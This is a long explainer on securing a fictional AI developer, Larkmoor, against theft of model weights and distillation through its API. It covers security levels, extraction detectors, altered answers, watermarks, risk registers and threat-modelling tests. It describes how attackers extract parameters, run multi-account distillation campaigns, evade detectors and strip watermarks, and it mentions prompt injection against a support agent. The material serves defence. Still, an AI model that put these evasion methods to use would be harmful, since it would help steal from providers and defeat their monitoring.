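Research ideas take up even less data than model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's framework to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They list 44 attack routes, including former employees, overheard conversations and screens readable through a window. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to a rival with computing power and skilled staff. Such a rival could use the method in every model it builds afterwards.

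The strongest protections for ideas would also change how people work. At the highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site. The framework allows Larkmoor to protect its weights at SL4 and its ideas at a lower level, but it should at least keep its training methods out of the files that all 30 training staff can read.

### What developers claim and what the law requires

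Developers describe their security in different terms, so comparing them takes some translation.

| Developer | Public position in 2025 | Relation to RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 protections, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing | Close to SL3, but Anthropic excluded some sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels that rise with a model's abilities | SL2 for several dangerous abilities, SL3 or SL4 for speeding up or automating AI research |
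| OpenAI | Its own security standard for models with "High" capability | No direct equivalent |

None of these is a claim to have reached SL5, and Google DeepMind's levels are targets rather than reports of what it has achieved. Anthropic's exclusion matters because RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminals. To judge how safe a developer's weights are, a customer should ask which attackers the developer's security is meant to stop and who tested it.

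California's SB 53 requires large developers of leading models to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Stolen weights count as such an incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so a company might not have to report other thefts under that provision. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour reporting deadline.

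The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing, and agree to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. They also commit to security measures such as tracking every place where they store weights. Larkmoor's map of where its weights go would be a good start on this.

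Publishing a framework doesn't show that the company follows it. In a separate report, RAND studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It identified four necessary elements: capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance and means of enforcement. The rules on protecting weights are weakest on compliance checks, because outsiders can read a framework but can't see who has opened the registry.

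### Whether a company can keep states out

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its evidence is strong, because state hackers have breached intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. A company that sells access to a model also has to keep the model's weights on machines that process requests from outside users.

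Some of the experts disagreed. A few thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The optimists have not explained how SL3 would stop an attacker with hundreds of specialists and knowledge of software flaws that the defenders haven't discovered. The pessimists underestimate how much the size of the weights matters. An agency that can break into almost any network still has to move hundreds of gigabytes out of this one, and most of the secrets that states have stolen were far smaller.

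Other people treat SL5 as an engineering project. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force that aimed to make it available to American developers within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says more than 50 people from AI companies, chip suppliers and national security are helping to write the plan. The resulting standard is intended for 2028 or 2029 and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because those take years to prepare. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo also led the 2024 RAND study, so someone can believe that SL5 is out of reach today and still think it achievable. But nobody has yet tested a finished SL5 system against a real state attacker.

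Keeping a state out for two years could also prevent much of the harm from a theft, even if the state eventually got in. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues that an AI capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once a leading developer has demonstrated it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a rival could train a model equal to Larkmoor's after two years with about an eighth of the computing power, and would have less reason to steal it. This argument is weaker if the state can come back to steal each new version.

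I think Larkmoor should assume that a state which made its weights a top priority could probably get them today. The controls are still worthwhile, because states can run only a handful of operations on that scale, and the same measures also stop criminals, insiders and less determined agencies. Larkmoor could aim for SL4, starting by dealing with the unexplained accounts, setting a single egress limit for all routes and reducing the number of people who can copy the files. It should also decide now whom it would warn if the weights were stolen.

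## Detecting extraction in API traffic and limiting what answers reveal

The controls on Larkmoor's weight files do not stop its rival, which needs only the answers that Larkmoor sells to any customer. Larkmoor can make those answers slower to collect, less useful for training another model and easier to trace, but each measure also affects honest customers.

The next table lists the controls in the order a provider would normally apply them, from before a customer's first query to after a rival releases its model.

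| Control | Nearest ATLAS mitigation, release 2026.07 | What it mainly hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production | Opening many false accounts |
| Rate limits | Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate | Recovering parameters |
| Withholding or rounding scores | Predictive AI Output Obfuscation | Recovering parameters, membership inference, model inversion |
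| Hiding reasoning traces | None | Distilling reasoning |
| Traffic monitoring | AI Telemetry Logging | Coordinated distillation |
| Altered responses | None | Distillation by suspected copiers |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | None | Denying that copying took place |

MITRE lists 37 mitigations, but none fits the last two controls or the hiding of reasoning. SecureWorld reports that the US agencies recommend output obfuscation against distillation campaigns. MITRE's current entry covers only predictive AI (models that return a score or category), so Larkmoor should describe in its own words what it does to text answers.

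### Identity checks and rate limits

Identity checks raise the price of each false account. If a convincing false identity cost $20, the 24,000 accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic reported would have cost $480,000, on top of at least about $720,000 for the answers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to create fraudulent accounts. Honest students and new companies may struggle to pass such checks because they have few records to show. Larkmoor would also have to store identity documents, which are worth stealing. The checks miss a rival that buys through a reseller or uses a stolen key.

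Rate limits work much better against some attacks than others. The next table assumes that every hostile account uses its full allowance.

| Daily limit per account | Recovering the last layer, 100 accounts | A million answers, 100 accounts | A million answers, 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 queries | 10 months | 1 day | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 queries | 8.4 years | 10 days | 1 hour |
| 100 queries | 84 years | 100 days | 10 hours |

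A limit of 1,000 queries a day would make the attack on the last layer impractical for an attacker with a hundred accounts, but would barely delay a large distillation campaign. If 2% of Larkmoor's customers had good reasons to exceed the limit, 20,000 would need an exemption. Larkmoor could start new accounts at 100 queries a day and ask for identity documents only from customers who want more.

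MITRE recommends setting limits for each user, key, organisation and device, and combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas. OWASP AI Exchange's *Threats through use* says these limits are meant to prevent experimentation, and warns that attacks needing few queries will get through. For example, extracting a whole book from Claude took fewer than 750 queries.

In July 2026, MITRE added a separate mitigation that limits the resources one request can use, including output length. A cap on output tokens works better against distillation than a cap on queries, because reasoning traces and long programs contain most of what someone copying a model wants, but it also inconveniences programmers who pay for long answers.

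### Withholding scores and reasoning

Rounding makes parameter recovery less precise. In the earlier two-input example, the exact answer 0.731 told the attacker that the first weight was 1. If the owner rounded it to 0.7, the attacker would calculate

log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

and be wrong by 15%. The attacker could regain some precision by looking for inputs at which the rounded answer changes, but this takes more queries. Hiding the probabilities altogether increased the number of queries about 50-fold in the 2016 experiments on simple yes-or-no models. A bank that buys such predictions would hardly notice the rounding, but without any probabilities it couldn't tell a borderline borrower from a safe one.

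At Larkmoor, withholding both log probabilities and logit biases would block the published attack on the last layer. It would also remove the probabilities required by LiRA, the membership test. Customers who use probabilities to find doubtful answers would lose that ability, so Larkmoor could offer the probabilities, but not the biases, to verified customers. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* points out that reducing the output does not help if the attacker can use the same or a similar model. This applies to companies that customise a public model.

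The rival can still train on text despite these measures. Replacing reasoning traces with summaries makes that training less effective, and Anthropic also looks for prompts that try to draw the reasoning out. With only summaries, honest customers can no longer see where an answer went wrong, which matters most to people building agents. Larkmoor could measure the benefit by training one small model on its full traces and another on the summaries, then comparing their scores.

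### Why each account looks innocent

Anthropic repeatedly saw prompts like one that told the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Any analyst might send such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Individual accounts can look equally harmless. If a campaign lasted three months, the average of 670 exchanges per account would be about seven a day, fewer than many students send while revising for an exam.

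A provider therefore has to compare accounts with each other. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. According to SecureWorld, the US agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. Both signs have innocent explanations. For example, a company that switches from another provider will start at full volume.

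These comparisons require records. MITRE recommends logging inputs and outputs, and notes that logging may deter attackers who want to stay hidden. But some customers will have chosen Larkmoor because it promised not to keep their prompts. For them, Larkmoor could keep only payment details, times and query counts, though this would make detection weaker.

### A detector that compares groups of queries

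*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, June 2026) describes a way to detect extraction by testing whether a window of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account or many, differs as a whole from normal traffic. The method does not judge any query by itself.

A small language model first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The detector then calculates a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

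MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *x′* are different queries from the window, *y* and *y′* are different queries from known normal traffic, and *k* is a similarity score that is near 1 for close embeddings and near 0 for distant ones. Suppose two normal queries have an average similarity of 0.40. If the window is also normal, all three averages should be about 0.40, and the result is about zero. If the window's queries resemble each other more (0.60) than they resemble normal traffic (0.35), the result is

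0.60 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.30

The detector sets its alarm threshold by comparing pairs of normal batches and taking the value that 95% of the resulting scores fall below, so it needs no examples of attacks. It scores each new window against 20 normal batches and averages the results, which probably explains why far fewer than 5% of normal windows triggered an alarm.

Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The attack queries came from four extraction methods and consisted of medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text based on Wikipedia. The normal queries came from real chatbot conversations and from standard datasets of questions, news and film reviews. The team mixed the two in different proportions and adapted six older detectors to the same task. The next table shows results for MMD and three of the adapted detectors.

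| Detector | Normal windows wrongly flagged | Found when 5% of queries are hostile | Found at 10% | Found at 25% | Found at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic, detected more of the most diluted attacks, but it also flagged one in seven windows of normal traffic. PRADA, which was designed for attacks on image classifiers, flagged 51.6% of honest users and only 49.0% of attackers in its original form.

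The large window matters when hostile queries are a small share of traffic. On five of the pairings, with 5% hostile queries, MMD detected 74.4% of attacks using windows of 1,500 queries but 1.2% using windows of 100. An attacker can also choose queries that look more normal. In one test, this reduced detection at 5% hostile queries from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

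The detector's main weakness is its dependence on clean reference traffic. When 1% of the reference queries were hostile, detection at the 5% level fell by about half. When 5% were hostile, the detector flagged 62.7% of normal windows and almost none of the windows with the same share of hostile queries. If a campaign had been running for months before Larkmoor installed the detector, the detector could therefore treat it as normal. Normal traffic also changes over time, so Larkmoor would have to keep updating the reference without adding a slow campaign's queries to it.

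Liu and colleagues ran these tests on stored datasets, not live traffic, and did not cover multi-turn conversations or tool use. Some pairings of normal and attack queries were also easier to tell apart than Larkmoor's traffic would be, because Larkmoor's honest customers write about many subjects. In one pairing, the normal queries were film reviews and the attacker's came from Wikipedia, so the difference in subject may have revealed the attack.

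The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which shares two authors with the June paper, supports this concern. It tested ten defences, including MMD, SEAT and PRADA, this time with batches of 50 queries. MMD and SEAT detected every batch from an attack that generated its own questions and follow-ups. Against an attack that drew mostly on real chatbot conversations, MMD detected none, and SEAT and PRADA each detected 5%. The false alarm rates mean little because they rest on only four normal batches.

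If each of Larkmoor's million accounts sent 50 queries a day, MMD would test about 33,000 windows daily, and a false alarm rate of 0.3% would produce about 100 false alarms. A campaign with 24,000 equally active accounts would make up only 2.4% of the traffic, less than the smallest share in the June tests. Larkmoor should therefore divide its traffic before running the detector, for instance by reseller, payment method or network, so that a campaign makes up more of some windows.

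### How many flags are right

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of Larkmoor's million accounts belong to a copier, and a detector flags 90% of hostile accounts and 1% of honest ones. It would flag

1,000 × 90% = 900 hostile accounts

999,000 × 1% = 9,990 honest accounts

Only about 8% of the flags would be right. If staff spent ten minutes on each, they would need about 1,800 hours, mostly to investigate honest customers. With 24,000 hostile accounts, about 69% of the same detector's flags would be right, so its usefulness depends on how large a campaign Larkmoor faces.

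Larkmoor can do much better by combining evidence. It could act only when a second, unrelated sign also points to the account, or it could group accounts that share payment details and act only when several in a group are flagged. The next table assumes that the second sign is as accurate as the first, that every group contains ten accounts, and that the accounts in a group are either all hostile or all honest.

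| Rule | Hostile accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag on one account | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Two independent signs on one account | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| At least three flags in a group of ten | 1,000 | 114 | 90% |

Grouping accounts catches even the hostile ones that the detector missed, because a hostile group of ten averages nine flags and an honest group of ten averages 0.1. An honest group has about a 1 in 8,800 chance of getting three or more flags.

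These figures hold only if mistakes about honest accounts are independent, and often they won't be. Ten translators at one agency may all send the same repetitive prompts, so a detector that wrongly flags one may flag them all. If every honest group behaved like that, 1% of honest groups would have all their accounts flagged, and grouping would barely help. Larkmoor should measure false alarms on real groups of honest customers, especially large companies and universities, before relying on the rule.

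### Sharing evidence between providers

A copier may also divide its work between several providers so that none of them sees the whole campaign. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The September advisory, AA26-251A, calls for more sharing, but SecureWorld notes that the advisory doesn't specify who should organise it or what legal protection companies would need. RTTNews' *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked to China* reports that US officials are also working on best practices for detecting large campaigns.

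Antitrust law is one obstacle, because AI providers compete with each other. If several of them agreed to refuse the same customer, a court might see an illegal boycott, and exchanging prices or customer lists would raise similar concerns. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection for sharing information about cyber threats, but its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. The act also lapsed for several weeks in 2025. Larkmoor's lawyers would need to check that the act is in force and covers distillation.

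Privacy law limits what the shared records can contain. In the EU, network addresses and payment details can be personal data, even after a company has replaced them with codes that providers can still match. Prompts are more sensitive because they may include a customer's medical history or business plans. Providers need a legal basis for sharing such data and should share no more than the purpose requires.

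Larkmoor could share coded payment and network identifiers from confirmed campaigns, leave out prompts and prices, and let each recipient investigate and decide for itself. Separate decisions reduce the antitrust risk. They also protect customers, because one provider's mistake could otherwise cut an honest company off from every leading model at once.

### Altering answers for suspected copiers

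Closing a suspicious account alerts its owner, who can then open another. The advisory therefore recommends altering the answers instead. SecureWorld lists three kinds of alteration: less depth of reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. The provider would not tell the account holder about the changes.

It is unclear how much this would hinder a copier. The October benchmark tested three methods of making answers less useful for training. ADS alters the model's word choices as it writes, DOGe retrains the model's last layer, and Trace Rewriting uses a model to rewrite each finished answer. The next table shows how much each method changed the students' average accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the attacks described earlier.

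| Defence | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Only one of the nine combinations lowered the student model's score by more than about a point, and two raised it slightly. These results may understate what the methods can do, because with only 1,000 queries the students may have learned little from the teacher even without them. But attackers can adapt, for instance by giving more weight to the most helpful answers.

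The case for secrecy is that a copier will switch to another account if they learn about the change, and may otherwise go on paying for poor training data. Supporters could add that a wrongly suspected customer keeps a working account, which is better than a ban.

But a banned customer knows that something is wrong and can appeal, whereas one whose answers have secretly been made worse may ship faulty software or rely on a shallow analysis while still paying full price. If Larkmoor acted on single flags, it would degrade answers for 9,990 honest customers to reach 900 hostile accounts. It might also break its contracts. SecureWorld points out that the advisory has given every heavy user a reason to wonder whether their answers have been downgraded.

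Independent evaluators are particularly exposed to altered answers, because they send many similar prompts on narrow subjects, often from new accounts. Altered answers could make a dangerous model look harmless or a good one look weak, and the evaluator would publish the wrong result. According to SecureWorld, the advisory says providers should tell researchers and evaluators about changes. Providers can do this only if they know who the evaluators are, and some evaluators use ordinary accounts to see what ordinary customers get.

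Copiers may also detect secret degradation. The agencies report that copiers already check whether a provider has altered its answers. A well-organised campaign can compare answers from several accounts, whereas an honest customer with one account has no reason to try. Secret degradation could therefore harm mostly honest customers.

The three forms of alteration should have different rules. Larkmoor could vary the style and reasoning of its answers for everyone, provided the reasoning stays correct, and say so in its terms, since customers would lose little. It should reduce the depth of reasoning only when several kinds of evidence agree and a person has reviewed the case. Its terms can say that it may limit service during an investigation without revealing which accounts it suspects. It should promise registered evaluators in writing that their answers will be unaltered, and truthfully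 tell anyone who asks whether their service is limited.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark does not slow copying, but it may help Larkmoor prove it later. One common type uses a secret key to favour certain tokens at each step. Suppose the key selects a quarter of the vocabulary each time. In 1,000 tokens of unmarked text, about 250 would come from the favoured set, with a standard deviation of

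√(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 13.7

The provider hopes that a student model trained on marked answers picks up the preference. If a rival's model produced 300, that would be 3.7 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

The October benchmark tested three such methods, ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity, and found that the mark often failed to carry over. ADFP usually gave no signal. More worryingly, for students made with QEDKS, Radioactivity reported a probability of about 1 in 40 million that the result was due to chance, whether or not the teacher's answers contained a watermark. A company that tested only the suspected copy would have mistaken this for strong evidence.

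Fingerprinting looks for copies without changing the original model's answers. The owner asks the suspected model a fixed set of questions and measures how often it chooses the same answers as the original. The benchmark tested one method, DuFFin, with 508 questions. Copies agreed with the original 25% to 47% of the time, and non-copies did so 28% to 71% of the time. A copy scored higher than a non-copy in only 2 of 12 comparisons. The test was somewhat harsh because three of the four non-copies came from the same model family as the original. But real suspects may well share a family with each other or with the accuser's model, and accusing an innocent company is a serious mistake.

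A copier can also reword the protected answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tested a lighter and a heavier form of rewording. Both weakened Radioactivity's signal, which was already too faint to prove anything. Rewording also lowered the student's accuracy, by up to 4 points with the lighter form and by 5 to 11 with the heavier one. These losses are larger than most of those caused by the defences designed to spoil the answers, although the two tests used different models.

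Watermarks burden honest customers less than many other controls do. Each of the three methods changed a student model's accuracy by less than one point, which suggests that the marked answers kept most of their value. Some customers will still object to a hidden mark that identifies their text as AI-generated.

A rival could also pick up Larkmoor's watermark innocently, because customers publish Larkmoor's answers on websites that other developers use for training. A positive test would then show that the rival's model had learned from Larkmoor's text, but not that the rival had opened a false account. Larkmoor would still need account records, payment details and the timing of queries to show that.

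Before adopting a watermark, Larkmoor should train several small models on watermarked answers and several on unmarked ones. If the watermark test cannot distinguish the two groups, its results will be weak evidence in court.

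## Ranking the risks, writing the threat model and testing it

Larkmoor's team now has an estimate for each thing an attacker could take, and a list of controls that would each cost money or inconvenience customers. It can't pay for all the controls at once. A risk register, a table with one row for each risk, lets managers compare the risks and see who is responsible for each.

### The register

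NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (enterprise risk management, 2025) builds each entry from an asset, a threat, a weakness and a consequence. Staff then record the likelihood, the impact and their product, which NIST calls exposure. Larkmoor also records what the attack would cost the attacker and any evidence that each control works.

The first half of its register describes the attacks. The team took the costs in rows 1 and 6 from query prices and guessed most of the other figures. The losses include customers' losses.

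| Row | Asset and form | Attacker | Access | Route | Cost to the attacker | Loss, with range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abilities, as answers | Rival developer | API accounts, reseller or cloud partner | Trains a model on a million long answers | $150,000 plus training | $20 million ($5–60 million) |
| 2 | Weights, as a full copy | State-backed group | Registry, or machines that run the model | Recruits an administrator at the cloud partner | $2.5 million | $400 million ($100 million–1 billion) |
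| 3 | Use of the model, on a customer's bill | Criminal | A customer's key | Finds the key in public code | $100 | $800,000 a year ($300,000–3 million) |
| 4 | Customer files, as text in replies | Fraudster | A support ticket | Prompt injection | $2,000 | $4 million ($1–20 million) |
| 5 | Letters about 1,000 trial patients, as files | Data broker | Training storage | Steals a password | $10,000 | $5 million ($1–20 million) |
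| 6 | Last layer of weights | Rival or researcher | API accounts | Sends 307 million queries | $1,500–6,000 | $50,000 ($10,000–500,000) |

The second half covers the controls.

| Row | Existing control | Evidence that it works | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 queries per account per day | None; 100 accounts could collect a million answers in a day | Head of API | 1 March 2027 |
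| 2 | Egress limit of 1 megabit a second | Held on the registry's main link in November 2026; other links untested | Head of infrastructure | 1 February 2027 |
| 3 | Spending cap on new accounts | A test account stopped at its cap in November 2026; older accounts have no cap | Head of billing | 1 March 2027 |
| 4 | Agent opens only the sender's file | None yet | Head of support software | 15 January 2027 |
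| 5 | The same egress limit | It fails, because the letters could leave in 16 seconds | Head of data | 15 January 2027 |
| 6 | 10,000 queries per account per day | By calculation, 100 accounts would need ten months | Head of API | 1 June 2027 |

Larkmoor can add ATLAS labels to each row, or the identifiers that Vassilev and colleagues give to attacks, such as NISTAML.033 for membership inference. Their index lists model extraction (NISTAML.031) only under predictive AI, so a company with a language model has to use the predictive AI identifier.

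NIST advises companies not to wait for a complete risk register before dealing with obvious problems. Larkmoor should disable the 12 unexplained registry accounts today, wherever weight theft ends up in the ranking.

### Three ways to rank the rows

Many companies score likelihood and loss from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Larkmoor scores a yearly chance of 1–10% as 2, 10–30% as 3, 30–70% as 4 and anything higher as 5. It scores losses below $100,000 as 1, and each further point represents a tenfold increase, up to 5 for losses above $100 million.

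A second method multiplies the actual estimates to get an expected loss per year. A third ignores probability and divides the attacker's expected gain by the cost of the attack. In the next table, Larkmoor gives no credit for untested controls, and the attackers' gains are again guesses.

| Row | Chance in a year | Score | Expected loss per year | Attacker's gain ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Abilities | 60% (30–80%) | 4 × 4 = 16 | $12 million ($1.5–48 million) | $5 million ÷ $150,000 = 33 |
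| 2. Weights | 5% (1–10%) | 2 × 5 = 10 | $20 million ($1–100 million) | $100 million ÷ $2.5 million = 40 |
| 3. Use | Nearly 100% | 5 × 2 = 10 | $800,000 ($300,000–3 million) | $8,200 ÷ $100 = 82 |
| 4. Customer files | 50% (20–70%) | 4 × 3 = 12 | $2 million ($200,000–14 million) | $40,000 ÷ $2,000 = 20 |
| 5. Letters | 3% (1–10%) | 2 × 3 = 6 | $150,000 ($10,000–2 million) | $20,000 ÷ $10,000 = 2 |
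| 6. Last layer | 15% (5–30%) | 3 × 1 = 3 | $7,500 ($500–150,000) | Below 1 |

The scores rank customer files (12) above weights (10), even though the expected loss from weight theft is ten times as large. This happens because each extra point on the loss scale represents ten times as much money, but moving from 4 to 5 raises the product by only a quarter.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that such scores only show order, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. In one of Krisper's examples, a US military standard would rate a fuel leak of 10 pounds once a week as a high risk and a leak of one ounce five times an hour as a medium one, even though the second leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. Krisper recommends replacing score tables with fully quantitative methods and was developing a tool of that kind, though the fuel-leak arithmetic doesn't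 depend on it.

Defenders of scores could reply that a guess of 5% is no better than a score of 2. The guess does have one advantage, which is that Larkmoor can work out how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. At a loss of $400 million, weight theft matches the expected loss from customer files when its yearly chance is

$2 million / $400 million = 0.5%

The team therefore only needs to know whether the chance is above 0.5%, not whether it is 3% or 8%. If the loss were only $100 million, the threshold would be 2%, which is within the team's range, so the ranking would probably be right, but not certainly.

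NIST also prefers ranges to single figures. In its example, experts put the chance of an attack on a payroll system at 50–70% and the loss at $1.7–2.4 million. NIST calculates the exposure as $1.02–1.44 million by holding the chance at 60% and varying only the loss. Varying both gives $850,000 to $1.68 million.

To turn a range into one figure, NIST suggests asking experts for an optimistic estimate *O*, a most likely one *M* and a pessimistic one *P*, then calculating

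(*O* + 4*M* + *P*) / 6

For Larkmoor's weights this gives (100 + 1,600 + 1,000) / 6, or $450 million. The standard deviation is usually estimated as (*P* − *O*) / 6. Anyone copying NIST's worked example should recalculate the standard deviation, because the example's formula gives $7,500 but its printed intervals imply $13,500.

Comparing the attacker's gain with the cost ranks stolen keys first, although they cause Larkmoor and its customers a fairly small loss. The team can use this comparison to check the likelihood column. If it had given key theft a 10% chance, a return of 82 times the attacker's cost should have made it reconsider that estimate. The method works badly for attackers who aren't after money, such as the forum members who used Mythos out of curiosity.

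Larkmoor should rank the rows by expected loss, but spend first where a dollar prevents the most loss. Extending the spending cap to older accounts might cost $50,000 and prevent $600,000 of theft a year, so it can come before a much larger project on the weights. Management should decide how much risk to leave in place. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level because it depends so much on the use.

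### STRIDE, attack trees and ATLAS on one goal

A ranking covers only the risks that somebody wrote down. *ThreatForest* (2026) calls STRIDE and attack trees the two foundations of systematic threat analysis, and notes that both rely on an expert to build the threat model by hand. Stealing model weights is a good attacker goal to use when comparing them with ATLAS.

A team using STRIDE draws how data flows through the system and checks each part for six kinds of threat. At Larkmoor's registry, these would be:

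- Spoofing: an intruder poses as one of the automated accounts.
- Tampering: someone alters the weights.
- Repudiation: several engineers share a login, so each can deny having copied the files.
- Information disclosure: someone copies the weights.
- Denial of service: someone deletes them or blocks access.
- Elevation of privilege: a program that may read one version gains access to all of them.

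Only one of the six is theft itself, so STRIDE is a useful corrective to a threat model that covers only theft.

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and splits it into smaller goals. If any one branch is enough (an "or"), the attacker's cost is that of the cheapest branch. If every branch is necessary (an "and"), the costs add up. The tree for obtaining a full copy of the weights has three main branches, and their costs are guesses.

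| Branch | Steps that must all succeed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Steal an automated account's password ($50,000) and stay hidden for 37 days ($5 million) | $5.05 million |
| Larkmoor's staff | Recruit a registry reader ($3 million) and carry out a drive ($1,000) | About $3 million |
| Cloud partner | Recruit an administrator ($2 million) and copy the weights from memory ($500,000) | $2.5 million |

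A tighter egress limit would make the network branch more expensive for the attacker, but the partner branch would still be the cheapest at $2.5 million. Closing the partner branch would raise the minimum only to $3 million, because the attacker could turn to Larkmoor's own staff. Larkmoor therefore needs to address the risks from both the partner's people and its own staff before it spends more on the network.

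The choice of root also affects which branches an attacker would consider. If the root were "get a model with Larkmoor's abilities", distillation would be a branch costing $150,000, and a commercial rival would have little reason to consider the other three branches.

With ATLAS, the team looks up the techniques that apply, such as AI Artifact Collection and Exfiltration via Cyber Means.

| Method | What it makes visible | What it misses |
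|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Alteration, deletion and copying that leaves no name in the log | Costs, the order of steps, and staff who misuse permission they properly hold |
| Attack tree | The cheapest route, and which controls leave it open | Routes nobody thought of, and harms other than the root |
| ATLAS | Steps that others have demonstrated or suffered | Bribery, portable drives and costs |

*CORTEX* (2025) describes ATLAS as threat intelligence, not a way of scoring risks. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) listed five attacks that were missing from ATLAS, including prompt stealing and property inference (learning facts about a whole dataset), though MITRE has updated it many times since.

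These methods combine well. *Question 2*, guidance from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, starts with attack trees to capture attacks that are possible but not yet seen, then concentrates on attacks with real-world evidence. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) adapts STRIDE to AI, for example by treating a jailbreak as elevation of privilege, then adds attack trees and risk scores. A threat model should state which STRIDE-AI it used, because an earlier framework with the same name had no severity scores, as *CORTEX* notes.

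### How well threat modelling works

Researchers have mostly tested whether a method finds the threats in a system. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used two applications deliberately built with flaws. From diagrams and descriptions alone, Microsoft's STRIDE tool covered 39 of the 70 known flaws and none of the 10 in an AI support assistant. The researchers' own language-model tool covered 65, including all 10 in the assistant.

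That comparison somewhat favours the new tool. Its total combines two runs on the larger application, and the scoring did not penalise irrelevant threats. The applications may also have been in the language model's training data, though the researchers renamed them to limit the effect. Even so, a general STRIDE tool is likely to miss AI flaws.

Methods designed for AI also have gaps. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. Nine of OWASP's ten risk categories applied to the system. Two of the methods found threats in four categories, and the third found threats in three. None found system prompt leakage, supply chain flaws or excessive agency.

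The last omission would be serious at Larkmoor, where a team could correctly record prompt injection against the support agent but overlook the agent's access to every customer's file. The study covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which category.

Documenting more threats does not always produce more useful ones. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team in the car industry using STRIDE documented 27 threats, but 15 lacked a clear attack scenario or weakness, leaving 12 that were usable. A second team, using a variant that concentrates on the most important risks, documented 13 threats, all of them usable.

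Language models can quickly write a first draft of a threat model. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 systems with 745 known threats, and found that they identified plausible threats but were less thorough and reliable than experts. Larkmoor could use a model to suggest rows and have its engineers check them. None of these studies measured whether a company with a threat model loses less to attackers, so Larkmoor needs to test its own controls.

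### Tests a reviewer can ask for

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has been developing playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends combining AI-specific steps from ATLAS with ordinary ones from ATT&CK, such as using a stolen key, so that an exercise covers the whole attack. Larkmoor can apply both ideas in four tests.

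**An extraction exercise with a fixed query budget.** Larkmoor gives two engineers written permission to copy one ability, such as repairing software, with 100,000 answers. At 10,000 tokens each and $15 per million, these cost $15,000. The engineers use accounts opened through the reseller, and the monitoring staff don't know the dates. If a small open model scores 40% before training and 52% afterwards, and Larkmoor's model scores 80%, the copy has closed

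(52 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 30%

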